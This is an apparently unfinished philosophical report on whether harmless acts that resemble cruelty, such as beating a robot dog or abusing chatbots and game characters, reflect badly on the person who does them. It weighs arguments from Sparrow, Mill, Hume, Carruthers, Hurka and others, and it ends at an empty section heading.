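# Whether harmless acts that resemble cruelty reflect badly on the person who does them

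## The question and the distinctions it needs

People sometimes kick robot dogs, insult chatbots, torment video game characters and stick pins in dolls. These acts would be cruel if done to an animal or a person. Onlookers often think worse of the people who do them, even when they agree that nothing suffered. Both moral philosophy and psychology bear on whether that judgment is fair. This report uses "look-alike" to mean anything that looks or acts as if it were conscious, whether or not it is.

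*Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020) uses the following case to help introduce an argument that a harmless act resembling cruelty can be cruel in itself. A man owns a robot dog that looks much like a real one and that flinches, cowers and cries as if in pain. He beats it, gets more and more enraged, and finally smashes it with a baseball bat. He bought it for this purpose, and he knows that it feels nothing. Most people who picture the scene recoil from the man but have some trouble explaining why.

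Milder versions have happened. In 2015 the robot maker Boston Dynamics published a video in which a man kicks a four-legged robot called Spot to show that it can regain its balance. Sparrow notes that many commenters felt sorry for the robot or called the kick cruel.

### What "no harm" takes for granted

A moral patient is a being that can itself be wronged. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, explain the idea by contrasting a wheelchair with a dog. A person's wheelchair matters morally because the person's life goes much worse without it, but it matters only for that person's sake. Someone who smashes it wrongs the owner, not the wheelchair. Most people think that a dog, however, matters for its own sake, and the usual reason is that a dog is sentient, meaning that it has conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Suffering is against the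 interests of whoever feels it, so a being that can suffer can be wronged.

Calling the beating of the robot dog harmless therefore assumes several things. The first is that the robot has no experiences. Hardly anyone would dispute this for a mechanical dog that runs a few programmed reactions, but people disagree a little more about more capable systems. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers that asked 247 people from two consciousness conferences which groups have some conscious members. Only 6% picked current AI systems, while 39% picked future ones. Respondents could not answer "don't know", so the figures probably leave out a good deal of uncertainty.

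The claim that a thing without experiences cannot be wronged is a further assumption. It follows from sentientism, the view that a thing is a moral patient if and only if it is sentient. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) adopts sentientism but notes that other philosophers reject it, and *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several of them. One, Ladak, concluded in 2024 that an AI system with complex enough preferences and goals may have moral standing whether or not it is conscious. A robot dog that only cowers on cue has no such preferences, so it does not meet this condition either.

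Finally, nobody else may be hurt. The man therefore has to own the dog. If it belonged to his neighbour, he would be guilty of vandalism, and there would be no puzzle. He also has to be alone, or at least out of sight of any child who has grown fond of it. When all of these assumptions hold, the man has no victim, and the recoil still needs explaining.

### Judging the act and judging the person

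Part of the explanation is that "he did something bad" can mean two things. It can be an act evaluation, which is a judgement of whether what someone did is permissible or wrong, or an agent evaluation, which is a judgement of what sort of person did it.

In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill distinguishes judging an act from judging the person who does it. He holds that a person's motive makes no difference to whether the act was right, but bears heavily on "the worth of the agent". Someone who saves a drowning man does the right thing, whether out of duty or in the hope of a reward. A critic, the Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies, objected that a tyrant who rescues his enemy from the sea only in order to torture him surely doesn't act rightly. Mill answered in a footnote that the tyrant is doing a different act, because the rescue is only the first step of something far worse. For Mill,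 the morality of an act depends on the intention, which is what the agent wills to do, while the motive is the feeling that makes him will it. A motive that leaves the act unchanged is evidence only about the agent, and it is the strongest evidence when it indicates a habitual disposition that is likely to lead to useful or hurtful actions.

The man with the robot dog intends to smash a machine that he owns. An engineer might smash the same model to find out how much its casing can take. On Mill's account both acts are permissible, and any difference lies in the two people's motives. But Mill refused to count a disposition as good if it mostly produces bad conduct, and on his account a bad disposition is bad because of the conduct it tends to produce. So a follower of Mill who thinks badly of the man must suppose that whatever drives him tends to lead to hurting creatures that can feel, which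 is a prediction about behaviour that could turn out false.

David Hume gave actions even less weight of their own. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he writes, "The external performance has no merit." He argues that when we praise an action, we are praising the motive behind it, and that we treat actions as signs of motives because we cannot observe motives directly. We blame a father for neglecting his child because the neglect shows a lack of affection. If we learn that a good motive was there all along but circumstances blocked it, we withdraw the blame. In a later section, *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume adds that the motive must come from something lasting in the person, since a single act with no settled trait behind it has no bearing on character. He also writes there that "Virtue in rags is still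 virtue," because we go on admiring a generous man in a dungeon, where he can do nobody any good.

The passage does not make the reverse claim, that the man with the bat is a case of vice in rags, meaning cruelty that happens to have no victim. The parallel is also shaky, because the prisoner would help people if someone let him out, whereas the man could easily beat a living dog and bought a robot instead. Perhaps he would never hurt a real dog, and the purchase is some evidence of that. On Hume's account, an observer should look for a lasting motive, but the account leaves open which motive this act is a sign of.

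The evaluation of an act can differ from the evaluation of the person who does it, in either direction. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what he ought to do, but this doesn't make him a better person. Mill describes the reverse case, in which a man betrays a friend's trust to serve another friend to whom he owes more. Mill calls the betrayal a crime, but the loyalty that led to it is a decent trait.

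Gibbard's example comes from a review of Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), which separates the permissibility of an action from the way the agent decided to do it, and treats blame as a response to what the action means given the agent's reasons. Scanlon's earlier paper, *Intention and Permissibility*, puts the point in terms of time. A moral principle can guide someone who is still deciding what to do, and it can also be used afterwards to appraise how that person decided. For example, a person might first ask whether he may smash a robot, and others might later ask what was going on in him when he smashed it.

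People outside philosophy seem to care a great deal about what an act shows about the person. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, argue that people who appear to be judging an act are often judging whether the person is good or bad. If so, someone can consistently say that a man did nothing wrong and still be unwilling to leave a dog with him. Some philosophers would not separate the two judgments so sharply. In virtue ethics, the tradition that starts from character, an act can be criticized for the character it expresses.

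### Three claims about the man with the bat

People who object to the mistreatment of robots give different reasons. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed each of 201 people one short video of people mistreating a robot and asked them to react in their own words. Some who saw a person tear the legs off a spider-like robot did not object ("Nothing, its a robot"). Those who saw people laugh at two-legged robots, kick them and push them over were more likely to criticise the people. One wrote that it is disrespectful to your own character to "emulate a bully". Another thought that someone who wants to treat a robot poorly probably wants to treat people poorly too. A third thought that someone who is rough with a humanoid robot may eventually be rough with an animal or a person.

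*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a study by Allen and Caviola that found similar answers. Participants who held back from harming an AI they did not think was sentient said that harming it was "just wrong", reflected bad character, or was a sign of a wider tendency to harm others.

These remarks contain three separate claims:

- The vice claim: mistreating a look-alike is itself an exercise of cruelty, whatever follows from it.
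- The evidence claim: mistreating a look-alike is a sign of a bad trait that the actor already has.
- The training claim: mistreating look-alikes makes people crueller to beings that can suffer.

The training claim is the oldest of these in the debate about robots, because it comes from Immanuel Kant's writing about animals. Kant held that animals have no moral status, but that people who are cruel to them may grow more likely to mistreat human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that this may be a good reason not to mistreat animals, but that it is a reason for the sake of other people and gives the animal no moral status of its own. Flattery's *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* describes the modern version, which holds that people have strong moral reason to treat some robots as if they had moral status, even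 if no robot ever could have it.

Any one of the three claims could be true while the other two are false, though they are easy to confuse. To start with the vice claim, suppose that nearly everyone, kind or unkind, would enjoy beating a robot dog on a bad enough evening, and that doing so has no lasting effect on them. Each beating might still be cruel while it lasted. But it wouldn't show who has a cruel character, since nearly everyone would enjoy it, and it would make nobody worse.

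Now suppose that smashing a robot is not cruel in itself and does not make callous people more callous, but that they are more drawn to it than other people are. Then only the evidence claim is true, because smashing a robot is a sign that a person may already be callous. Similarly, buying a crowbar is not a crime, but burglars presumably buy more crowbars than other people do.

The training claim could be true even of gentle people whose employer assigns them to kick robots all day to test the robots' balance. They take no pleasure in it, and the assignment reveals nothing about their characters. But after a few years of ignoring the robots' yelps, they might pay less attention when a real dog yelps.

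If the evidence claim is true, observers have grounds to think worse of the man, but his act may still be permissible. If the training claim is true, the act was less harmless than it seemed, because a dog or person may later suffer because of it, and even Mill would accept that as a reason against doing it. The two claims are also hard to tell apart in practice. If a study found that people who abuse robots are more often cruel to animals, that could be because cruel people seek out robots to abuse, or because abusing robots made them cruel.

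### Four facts behind any verdict

The phrase "he beat a robot dog" leaves out much of what we need to judge him fairly. Any judgment depends on what the thing is, what he believes it is, what he wants and what he does.

Whether the act has a victim depends on what the man is beating, and he may be wrong about what that is. If the robot is so lifelike that he takes it for a living dog and beats it anyway, nothing suffers. But he set out to hurt a dog, and few people would think better of him because he was mistaken. If he beats a living dog that he takes for a robot, the dog suffers badly, but people would more likely accuse him of carelessness than cruelty.

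A person's motive can affect how we judge him just as much. The man in the Boston Dynamics video kicked Spot to show what it could do. Boyd (2025), in *Is It Okay to Be Mean to AI?*, describes a customer who ordered 18,000 waters from an AI system at a Taco Bell drive-through and temporarily crashed it. Boyd suggests that the customer may have acted less from cruelty than from indignation at a machine that had taken a person's job and did it badly. Sparrow's man is in a rage, but most people would probably find a calm man who enjoyed the whimpering more worrying.

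The actor's behavior includes how long he goes on, how often he comes back to it, and whether he went out of his way to get a model that cries. Onlookers can see this behavior, but they have to guess his beliefs and wishes from it. Much of the disagreement about such cases may come from people guessing differently.

The vice claim is about what cruelty is, so philosophical argument and the comparison of cases can help assess it, but records of later conduct could not settle it. Testing the evidence claim requires data on whether people who mistreat look-alikes have bad traits more often than people who do not. Testing the training claim requires experiments or long follow-ups that show whether mistreating look-alikes changes the people who do it.

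## The argument that a harmless act can itself be cruel

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who imagined the man with the bat, defends the vice claim partly because the training claim is hard to settle. He points out that scholars have argued for decades about whether violent games and pornography change how people behave, and remain split into two camps that scorn each other. Objecting that beating robots breeds cruelty will therefore persuade only the camp that already agrees. Sparrow wants an objection that holds even if beating robots has no effect on how anyone treats animals or people.

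### From feelings to vice

His argument comes from virtue ethics, and it has four steps:

1. A vice consists partly of characteristic thoughts, feelings and fantasies, and not only of a tendency to act.
2. Enjoying the "torture" of a robot is one of the feelings that make up cruelty.
3. So a person who enjoys it is being cruel, whatever he goes on to do.
4. An act that comes from a vice deserves moral criticism, even if it harms nobody.

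Vices plausibly consist partly of feelings. A man who never harms his neighbour but is delighted whenever the neighbour's business does badly is still envious. Sparrow (2017) argued in *Robots, rape, and representation* that desires also bear on someone's character, whether or not the person is likely to act on them. The paper is about sex robots that could refuse consent, which would let a user act out a rape. Sparrow concluded that someone who enjoys this shows himself to be sexist and cruel, even if he never assaults a woman.

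Sparrow's argument depends mostly on his 2020 claim that "only a cruel person would take pleasure in 'torturing' a robot". This could be a generalisation about people, like the claim that only a heavy smoker would cough like that, in which case it is a version of the evidence claim and needs data. Or it could be a claim about what cruelty is, namely that anyone who enjoys such a thing is already being cruel, just as anyone who enjoys a friend's failure is already being spiteful. Sparrow needs the second meaning because he wants a conclusion that no study of later behaviour could overturn.

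Even if a single beating with a bat is cruel, it does not give a man a cruel character. Sparrow wrote in 2017 that traits show themselves only over long periods, so we have to ask what someone tends to do.

Sparrow also describes two cases in which the bad attitude is easier to identify. In one, a man owns a black robot butler and a white one. He is polite and gentle to the white robot, but he swears at the black one and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people will find this both racist and wrong. I think this case is more persuasive than the robot dog because the man's gentleness to the white robot suggests that he doesn't simply like hitting machines.

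In the other case, a man builds a robot that looks like his former partner and sexually assaults it. She may never find out, so her distress can't be what is wrong with the act. Sparrow adds that if she did find out, it would be unclear why she should be so upset unless there was already something wrong with what he did.

### Astrid and her cat

The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives an example that involves no other people. Astrid, a very rich woman who is tired of life on Earth, leaves for good in a rocket. She has no radio and only a cat for company, so nobody will ever know what she does on board. Some way into the journey, she gets bored and starts using the cat as a dartboard.

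Carruthers expects his readers to think this is very wrong, and he agrees, but his moral theory makes it hard to say why. As a contractualist, he takes moral rules to be the ones that rational agents would agree on to govern how they treat each other. He argues that such agents would have no reason to give animals moral standing, so Astrid does not wrong the cat. He says her act is wrong because it shows that she is cruel.

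Most people have a simpler explanation, which is that the darts hurt the cat, so the case is a poor guide to robots. But Carruthers also tells a version closer to the robot dog. Astrid brings a human companion, who dies on the way, and she cuts up his body and feeds it to the cat piece by piece. He had once told her that he did not care what happened to his corpse. Nothing suffers and nobody's wishes are ignored, yet Carruthers still thinks she acts very wrongly, because she shows a disrespectful attitude to her companion and to humanity in general. If he is right, an act can be wrong without a victim. But a reader who finds the act merely grisly has some reason to doubt the vice claim as well.

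Carruthers and Sparrow disagree about what makes a cruel character bad. Carruthers thinks it is bad because a cruel person is likely to be cruel to other people. In his view, the link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people depends on the culture. He says that in a society that keeps no pets and does not use animals to teach children kindness, someone who slowly strangles a dog, perhaps because he believes it improves the meat, would not be displaying cruelty. If the same is true of robots, beating one is cruel only where people's feelings about robots are tied to their feelings about each other, and psychologists would have to find out where that is. So Carruthers's version of the vice claim depends on something like the evidence claim, while Sparrow's does not.

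We can see the difference by supposing that Astrid's cat is a robot that yowls whenever a dart hits it. She will never meet a living creature again, so she can't go on to hurt one, and neither the evidence claim nor the training claim applies. Sparrow would still call her cruel if she enjoys the yowling. Carruthers could call her cruel only if enjoying a robot's yowls is part of a trait that generally makes people a threat to others. Someone who doesn't object to this version of Astrid probably never believed the vice claim and was only worried about future victims.

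If we condemn acts for the traits they show, we may have to condemn more than we expected. Carruthers tried to keep his argument from applying to factory farming by pointing out that the workers are earning a living, which is not a trivial motive. Boonin-Vail replies in *Contractarianism Gone Wild* that people can usually choose between different ways of earning a living, and that the customers who pay the workers' wages have only a trivial motive, since they could eat vegetable lasagna instead of meat lasagna. If causing suffering for trivial reasons shows a bad character, then so does buying the meat lasagna. The vice claim could still be true, but people who recoil from the man with the bat and also eat factory-farmed pork should be uncomfortable with what it implies.

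The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), offers a way to explain what is wrong with Astrid that doesn't depend on any link to later harm. For Hurka, virtues and vices are attitudes to good and evil things. Pain is an evil, so wanting it, pursuing it or enjoying it for its own sake is a further evil, while being saddened by it is good. The pain does not have to be real. A man who enjoys picturing his neighbour in agony has the wrong attitude to pain, and so does Astrid if she enjoys the robot cat's yowls because she hears them as the yowls of a cat in pain.

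### Whether the act is wrong, or only the person

Even if Astrid does enjoy the yowls in that way, this does not settle whether it is wrong for her to throw the darts.

Michael Slote's agent-based virtue ethics implies that a harmless act can itself be cruel. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, describes this as the view that an act's moral status depends entirely on the motives and character behind it, not on its consequences, and counts Sparrow as a follower. If this view is correct, a man who hits a robot with a bat out of cruelty acts wrongly, but an engineer who does the same to test the robot's casing does not.

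The view that bad motives make an act wrong has the odd result that Gibbard's publicity-seeking tyrant acts wrongly when he spares an innocent man from torture. The view is also awkward as advice. If a man asks whether he may smash his robot, the answer depends on why he wants to, which he can't change at will.

Scanlon's distinction between the permissibility of an act and its meaning avoids these problems. It can be permissible for the man to smash his own robot even if onlookers think less of him for his reasons. Accepting this means giving up the claim that he has a duty to leave the robot alone, although he might still have good reason to worry about himself.

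Other people think the beating shows nothing about the man, because there is no victim and he is only pretending. Game scholars sometimes speak of a "magic circle" around play and fiction, inside which ordinary moral judgments do not apply. Sparrow has some sympathy with this view. He grants that art and literature would be fraught if every thought they prompted counted as a real commitment, and he notes that the philosopher Stephen Kershnar argues that enjoying fantasies of immoral acts need not reflect badly on anyone's character. Sparrow's reasoning also seems to condemn consenting adults who act out a rape, and many people would say that what they do is nobody else's business.

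But we criticise people for enjoying racist caricatures, which are also only representations. And it is hard to believe that the man with the two butlers has shown nothing about himself. So I don't think the magic circle works as a general rule, though it may give the right answer about many people.

Slote and Scanlon would both allow an observer to think worse of the man. Which of them is right therefore matters less to the observer than to the man, who wants to know whether he has to stop.

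### What the person enjoys

All of this assumes that the man enjoys the robot's whimpering because it is like a dog's suffering. He might be enjoying something else, and we can get some idea of what it is by asking what would spoil his fun.

If the man would lose interest once the whimpering and flinching were switched off, he is probably enjoying the apparent suffering. If he would enjoy smashing an old printer just as much, he enjoys breaking things, which may be wasteful or childish but is not cruel. He might also enjoy breaking a rule, like a teenager who swears in church, in which case he would lose interest if nobody minded. That may show some contempt for other people's feelings, but it isn't pleasure in suffering. Only pleasure in the apparent suffering supports Sparrow's claim that the man is cruel.

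Even that pleasure can be innocent. Someone might delight in how convincingly the robot cowers, as people admire a good special effect. On Hurka's account this is not a vice, because the person enjoys the engineering and not the thought of a dog in pain.

Sparrow has a good reply for the worst cases. He asks why anyone would design or seek out a robot that cries out that someone is raping it, unless the scene referred to the rape of a woman. We can ask the same about a man who buys a whimpering robot dog to beat, since he could have bought something cheaper if he only wanted to break something.

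Sparrow also argues that what an act represents depends on how the community understands it, not on the private desires of the person who does it. A man might be attracted to a woman-shaped robot precisely because it is a robot. Sparrow holds that when this man has sex with it, the act still represents sex with a woman, because nearly everyone else would understand it that way. Sparrow may be right about what the act represents, but this doesn't support the vice claim. If vices consist partly of feelings, the feelings that count are the ones the man actually has, and the community's interpretation doesn't change them. Similarly, the fact that an act looks like torturing a dog doesn't show that the person doing it enjoys the idea of torturing dogs.

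Another gap in the argument is that Sparrow's man acts out of rage, not pleasure. He may be angry with his boss and hitting whatever is within reach, or he may be angry with the "dog" for cowering, which seems much uglier. The man who beats the black butler may not enjoy it either, and his contempt is what looks bad. The argument from pleasure therefore doesn't cover all the cases that make people recoil. A defender of the vice claim would have to say which kinds of anger and contempt also count as cruelty when they have no victim.

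### Why kindness to a robot might not be kindness

Sparrow holds that cruelty to robots is real cruelty but that kindness to them is not real kindness. Yet if a person's feelings are enough to make beating a robot dog cruel, they should also be enough to make it kind to pat the dog every day, take it for walks, give it treats and speak to it gently. Sparrow noticed this asymmetry in 2017 and left it for later research, and his 2020 paper tries to justify it. He had not tested experimentally how many people share his intuition, but the audiences at his talks mostly seemed to.

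He starts from the claim that virtue is precarious. There are more ways to be vicious than virtuous, just as there are more ways to be sick than healthy, so an apparent virtue is more likely to be fake than an apparent vice is. Mistaking a vicious person for a good one also does more harm than failing to notice a good one, because the vicious person can go on doing harm, while the good person will probably stay good. It therefore makes sense to be more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice.

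Sparrow thinks this explains how we judge failed attempts. We regard a bungled murder as nearly as bad as a successful one, but if someone's attempt to help is hopelessly incompetent, we start to doubt whether he cared very much. Cruelty to a robot is bound to fail, since the robot can't suffer, but it still expresses a cruel disposition. Kindness to a robot is also bound to fail, and this makes it much harder to count as kindness. Sparrow admits that it is still some evidence of a kind disposition, so the argument does not fully establish his conclusion.

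The comparison with murder is not quite right, however, because a bungling murderer believes that his victim can die, while the man with the bat knows that the robot feels nothing and so isn't trying to hurt it. The comparison fits someone who beats a robot because he thinks it is a living dog. If the man knows what he is hitting, the case against him has to be based on what he enjoys or feels while he does it.

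Sparrow's other argument relies on Aristotle's view that every virtue requires practical wisdom, an understanding of what is good and how the world works. A person with practical wisdom would know that a robot cannot benefit from kindness, so patting it does nothing for the welfare of people or animals, which is what kindness aims at. Vice does not require practical wisdom, since a foolish person can be as cruel as anyone else.

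Sparrow allows two exceptions. First, someone who winces when she sees a person kick a robot dog may do so out of concern for real dogs, and then her reaction is evidence of a kind disposition. It is harder to see how patting a robot could express affection for real dogs. Second, someone may reasonably mistake a robot for the real thing. If it is so lifelike that nobody could be expected to tell it was a robot, then treating it kindly may be real kindness. In 2020 Sparrow thought engineers were a long way from building robots that would fool people for more than a moment in ordinary circumstances.

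One of Coeckelbergh's several objections is that even if people are quicker to condemn vice than to praise virtue, it does not follow that they should be. Perhaps they ought to praise kindness more, including kindness to robots. This would be a good reply if Sparrow were only reporting a habit, but he also argues for it on the grounds that mistakes about virtue do more harm than mistakes about vice.

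A stronger objection is that vice requires knowledge too. Coeckelbergh thinks of vice as deliberate, so a vicious person must know enough about the world to do wrong and enough about the good life to know that it is wrong. Ignorance would then excuse vice as well as prevent virtue. I doubt that a cruel person needs to know that cruelty is wrong, since some cruel people think they are in the right. But the objection raises a problem for Sparrow. The woman who pats her robot dog and the man who beats his may both know that their dogs are machines. If she lacks practical wisdom because she substitutes a representation for the real thing, then he lacks it for the same reason.

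The remaining part of the asymmetry is the idea that kindness has to aim at somebody's real good, while cruelty does not have to aim at anybody's real harm. This is somewhat plausible, but the vice claim does not depend on it. Hurka's account seems to treat the two sides alike, so if enjoying imagined pain is bad, then enjoying imagined happiness is good. Someone can therefore reject Sparrow's asymmetry and still think that the man with the bat is cruel.

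Coeckelbergh also compares robots to flight simulators. Pilots learn real skills in them, so a person might practise kindness on a robot, knowing that it is practice, in order to be kind to people later. Sparrow does not deny this, but he argues that the practice is not itself kindness.

The most serious objection to the vice claim concerns isolated agents. Coeckelbergh asks us to imagine an agent who cannot affect anything in the world, and he doubts that it would make sense to call this agent's character virtuous. He concludes that virtue must depend partly on consequences. Astrid with her robot cat is very nearly such an agent, so if Coeckelbergh is right, it is doubtful whether she can be vicious either.

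Hume's generous prisoner is not a clear counterexample, since we may admire him only because he would help people once he was free. We can similarly ask whether Astrid would hurt a real cat if she had one. Someone who thinks the badness of her enjoyment depends entirely on the answer has replaced the vice claim with the evidence claim. Sparrow has to say that her enjoyment is bad whether or not she would hurt a real cat.

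### Practical wisdom for and against moral consideration

If Sparrow is right about practical wisdom, a wise person would not beat a robot for fun, but she would not think she owed it kindness either. Other philosophers who start from virtue ethics disagree about how much consideration a look-alike should get.

In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) argue that social robots deserve moral consideration but not rights. They agree with Sparrow that abusing a robot reveals a defect in the abuser's character, and add a form of the training claim, that the abuse encourages the same behaviour in the abuser and in others. Unlike Sparrow, they think people can exercise virtues as well as vices in their dealings with robots.

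They also try to explain why this applies to robots and not to cars or toasters. A social robot responds to its user as if it recognised him as a person, and he tends to respond to it as a companion. His feelings are real even though the robot's response is simulated. They think it makes little difference whether he knows the robot is a machine, because much of a person's character consists of habits and emotional responses that come before reflection.

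Cappuccio and colleagues consider the objection that a person with practical wisdom would see that a robot isn't a person and treat it accordingly. They reply that practical wisdom is partly well-trained feeling, and that the objection mistakes it for detached calculation. A compassionate person can't easily turn off her compassion for things that look alive, and if she forced herself to, she might lose some of her empathy for everyone else. They do not insist on consideration in every case. A worker whose job is to kick robots to test their balance has never had a social relationship with the robots, so Cappuccio and colleagues do not blame him for refusing to empathise.

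This explains reasonably well why a kind person might hate to be harsh to a robot. It is less informative about a person who finds it easy. He may be callous, or he may just never have thought of robots as companions, like the worker.

Miyahara and Shimizu, in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, use the concept of practical wisdom to argue against moral treatment of chatbots. They begin with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine wanted Google to respect LaMDA's requests, such as to be asked for consent before experiments. Listening to such requests might seem compassionate, whoever or whatever made them.

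Miyahara and Shimizu answer that a virtue, for Aristotle, lies between too little and too much. A friendly person is pleasant to others most of the time, but she will still confront a friend who makes a bigoted remark. Similarly, someone who responds to a chatbot's pleas exactly as she would to a colleague's is too compassionate. A wise person would question her impression that she is talking to someone and look at what prompted the words. LaMDA's statement that it wanted everyone to know it was a person came after Lemoine asked whether it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. When the writer Janelle Shane asked another language model, GPT-3, what it was like to be a squirrel, the reply was that being a squirrel was very exciting.

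Their argument is about whether to take a chatbot's requests seriously. They mention abusive language as another way people might mistreat chatbots, but they set it aside. So their argument is no excuse for a man who threatens a chatbot until it begs him to stop, and enjoys the begging. If Sparrow is right, he can be cruel even if he knows better than Lemoine what he is talking to.

*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026), an article by van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, goes further and finds a moral fault in treating chatbots with respect. They adopt an account of dignity in which respect between people is mutual, because each person recognises the other's authority to make moral demands. A chatbot cannot return this recognition. They argue that users who treat it as they would another moral agent therefore fail in their duty to respect their own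 dignity. They call these violations subtle but significant, and discuss four uses of chatbots: looking up information, customer service, advice and companionship.

If they are right, a harmless act can be wrong without being unkind to anyone, because the user fails to respect himself. Their reasoning also seems to count against some rudeness to chatbots. A customer who scolds a chatbot and demands an apology is treating it as something that could owe him an apology. But that would be a failure of self-respect rather than cruelty, and he could be guilty of it without enjoying anything's apparent pain.

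## Comparing cases: acting, testing, games and cruelty for pleasure

One way to find out what makes a harmless act look cruel is to compare two cases that differ in a single respect. If people think worse of the person in only one case, that difference probably explains why. The method suits this subject because people can do the same outward act for different reasons.

### The same movement for different purposes

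Every night an actor stabs a colleague with a stage knife, and the colleague screams. Nobody in the audience thinks worse of the actor. Another man stabs a shop dummy at home because he likes to imagine that it is a person dying. Neither man hurts anybody, but most people would be wary of the man with the dummy.

These two cases differ in several respects, so it helps to change one at a time. If a soldier stabs the dummy in bayonet practice because a sergeant told him to, most of the suspicion goes away. If the actor stays after rehearsal to keep stabbing a prop body because he likes to imagine it is real, the suspicion comes back. An actor who loves playing murderers is less worrying, since he may simply enjoy doing a difficult scene well. What a person enjoys seems to matter most, and this is easier to tell when nobody is making him act as he does.

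The man who kicked Spot for Boston Dynamics was also doing his job. The Independent's *Robot dog* notes that Spot briefly seems to cower, and that the video ends with a message that no robots were harmed. A passer-by who kicks the same robot for fun doesn't have the excuse of doing a job.

Sparrow discusses a real case in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, published by Monash Lens. A young woman on a night out in Brisbane saw a dog-shaped robot trotting towards her and kicked it hard in the head. Sparrow calls her impulse "quintessentially human" and suggests that some hostility to robots in public places may be healthy in a democracy, since governments increasingly use them to spy on and police people. She may also have been startled. We can therefore infer very little about her from a single kick. If she had followed the robot down the street, kicking it again and laughing whenever it stumbled,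 fright would no longer explain her behaviour.

The Boston Dynamics employee drew some criticism even though he had a good purpose. CNN's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) reports that people on Reddit called the video "rude". One user knew that the robot was not sentient but still expected to feel "a twinge of guilt after kicking it". The animal rights group PETA said that kicking a robot was far better than kicking a dog, but that most reasonable people found even the idea of such violence inappropriate. These are mostly reactions to the kick, and someone can feel that twinge without believing that the employee is a bad man.

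### Whom the robot stands for

In Sparrow's example, an owner is polite to his white robot butler and beats his black one. The comparison is useful because the owner's temper and beliefs about machines are the same in both cases. If the robots are otherwise identical, only their colour can explain why he treats them differently. Sparrow cites a 2018 experiment by Bartneck and colleagues as evidence that people attribute race to robots based on their colour, so the colour may be more than paint to the owner.

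Now suppose one robot butler is green and the other blue, and he beats the blue one. He seems strange and perhaps violent, but nobody would call him a racist. If he beats the black and white robots equally, he seems less racist and more violent. So the original case is good evidence of his attitude to black people, but not obviously of cruelty in general.

A robot can also represent a particular person, as in Sparrow's case of the man who builds a copy of his former partner. If the robot had a stranger's face, or looked like her only by accident and he had not noticed, we could not infer anything about his feelings towards her from what he does to it. The effort he put in also matters. Someone who tears up a photograph on the day of a break-up may stop being angry within days, but building a lifelike robot takes much longer, so a brief burst of anger cannot explain it.

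### The gamer's dilemma

Few people think that playing violent video games makes someone cruel, although players might look bad by these standards. They choose to play, they do it for pleasure, and many keep it up for years.

The philosopher Matt McCormick asked in 2001 whether it is wrong to take part in simulations of immoral acts. He thought utilitarians and Kantians had no substantial objection to violent games, but Aristotelians did. On this view, people who indulge in simulated wrongdoing cultivate the wrong sort of character, which harms them by taking them further from a flourishing life.

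Patridge (2010), in *The incorrigible social meaning of video game imagery*, replies that McCormick's argument, a version of the training claim, misses what disturbs us. She imagines a friend who comes out of a virtual reality suite and cheerfully says that she has been enjoying simulated child abuse, and that there is no need to worry because the children weren't real. Most of us would think that she was already a worse person than we had believed, and this would disturb us more than the possibility that the hobby might make her worse.

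Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, turned the contrast between these two kinds of game into a puzzle. Virtual murder hardly bothers anyone, and a player might call it no worse than taking a pawn in chess, because nobody dies. Most people find simulated child abuse intolerable, though no child suffers in it either. Unless the two differ morally, we have to permit both or condemn both. Luck examined five attempts to find a moral difference. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Gamer's Dilemma* (2014), a blog post on the paper, agrees with him that it is not enough to say that society accepts one and not the other, because that acceptance itself needs justifying.

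One promising answer is that the two acts suggest different motives. People who shoot characters in a game can enjoy the aiming, the competition or the story. Patridge remarks that enjoying the game *Mafia Wars* seems to reveal nothing about someone's attitude to organised crime, just as enjoying *FarmVille* reveals little about their attitude to farming. But she finds it very hard to imagine someone enjoying simulated child abuse without a sexual interest in children. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's *Splintering the gamer's dilemma* (2020) similarly traces the puzzle to people's different expectations about the two players' motives.

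This answer explains why we might think worse of a player, but it does not show that what she did was impermissible. Coghlan (2025) argues that words for character traits, such as "integrity", suit private play better than "permissible" and "impermissible". The answer also implies that some virtual violence should worry us. A player who ignores the aims of a game and spends his evenings trapping one character to hear it beg can't say that he plays for the competition.

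### Social meaning

Patridge's main proposal is that some images have an "incorrigible social meaning", which is very hard to overturn because it comes from the history of a particular society. Her example is a cartoon of Barack Obama eating watermelon. In the United States the cartoon is a racist insult even if the cartoonist meant it as a compliment, because racists there have long used such pictures to demean black people. In another country it might not have that meaning.

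She applies this to *Custer's Revenge*, a 1982 game that rewards the player with the rape of a captive Native American woman. Suppose a friend enjoys it and protests that it's only a game. He may be racist or sexist without admitting it, or he may not know the history. Patridge is most interested in a friend who knows the history and has no such attitudes, but still can't see why the history should spoil his fun. She thinks he lacks sensitivity and sympathy towards the people the game demeans. She does not conclude from his enjoyment of one game that he is a racist.

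Social meaning explains well why it matters that the butlers are black and white rather than blue and green, but it is less helpful with other cases. Patridge allows that "it's only a game" is a fair reply from someone who shoots aliens or spies. She also concedes that what is wrong with enjoying sexualised images of children does not seem to depend on any society's history, so social meaning is not a complete answer to Luck. Her criticism also largely fails to apply to the man with the robot dog, because her main examples concern the oppression of groups of people. Where it does apply, it is a charge of insensitivity, which is a milder fault than cruelty.

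### Do other people share these intuitions?

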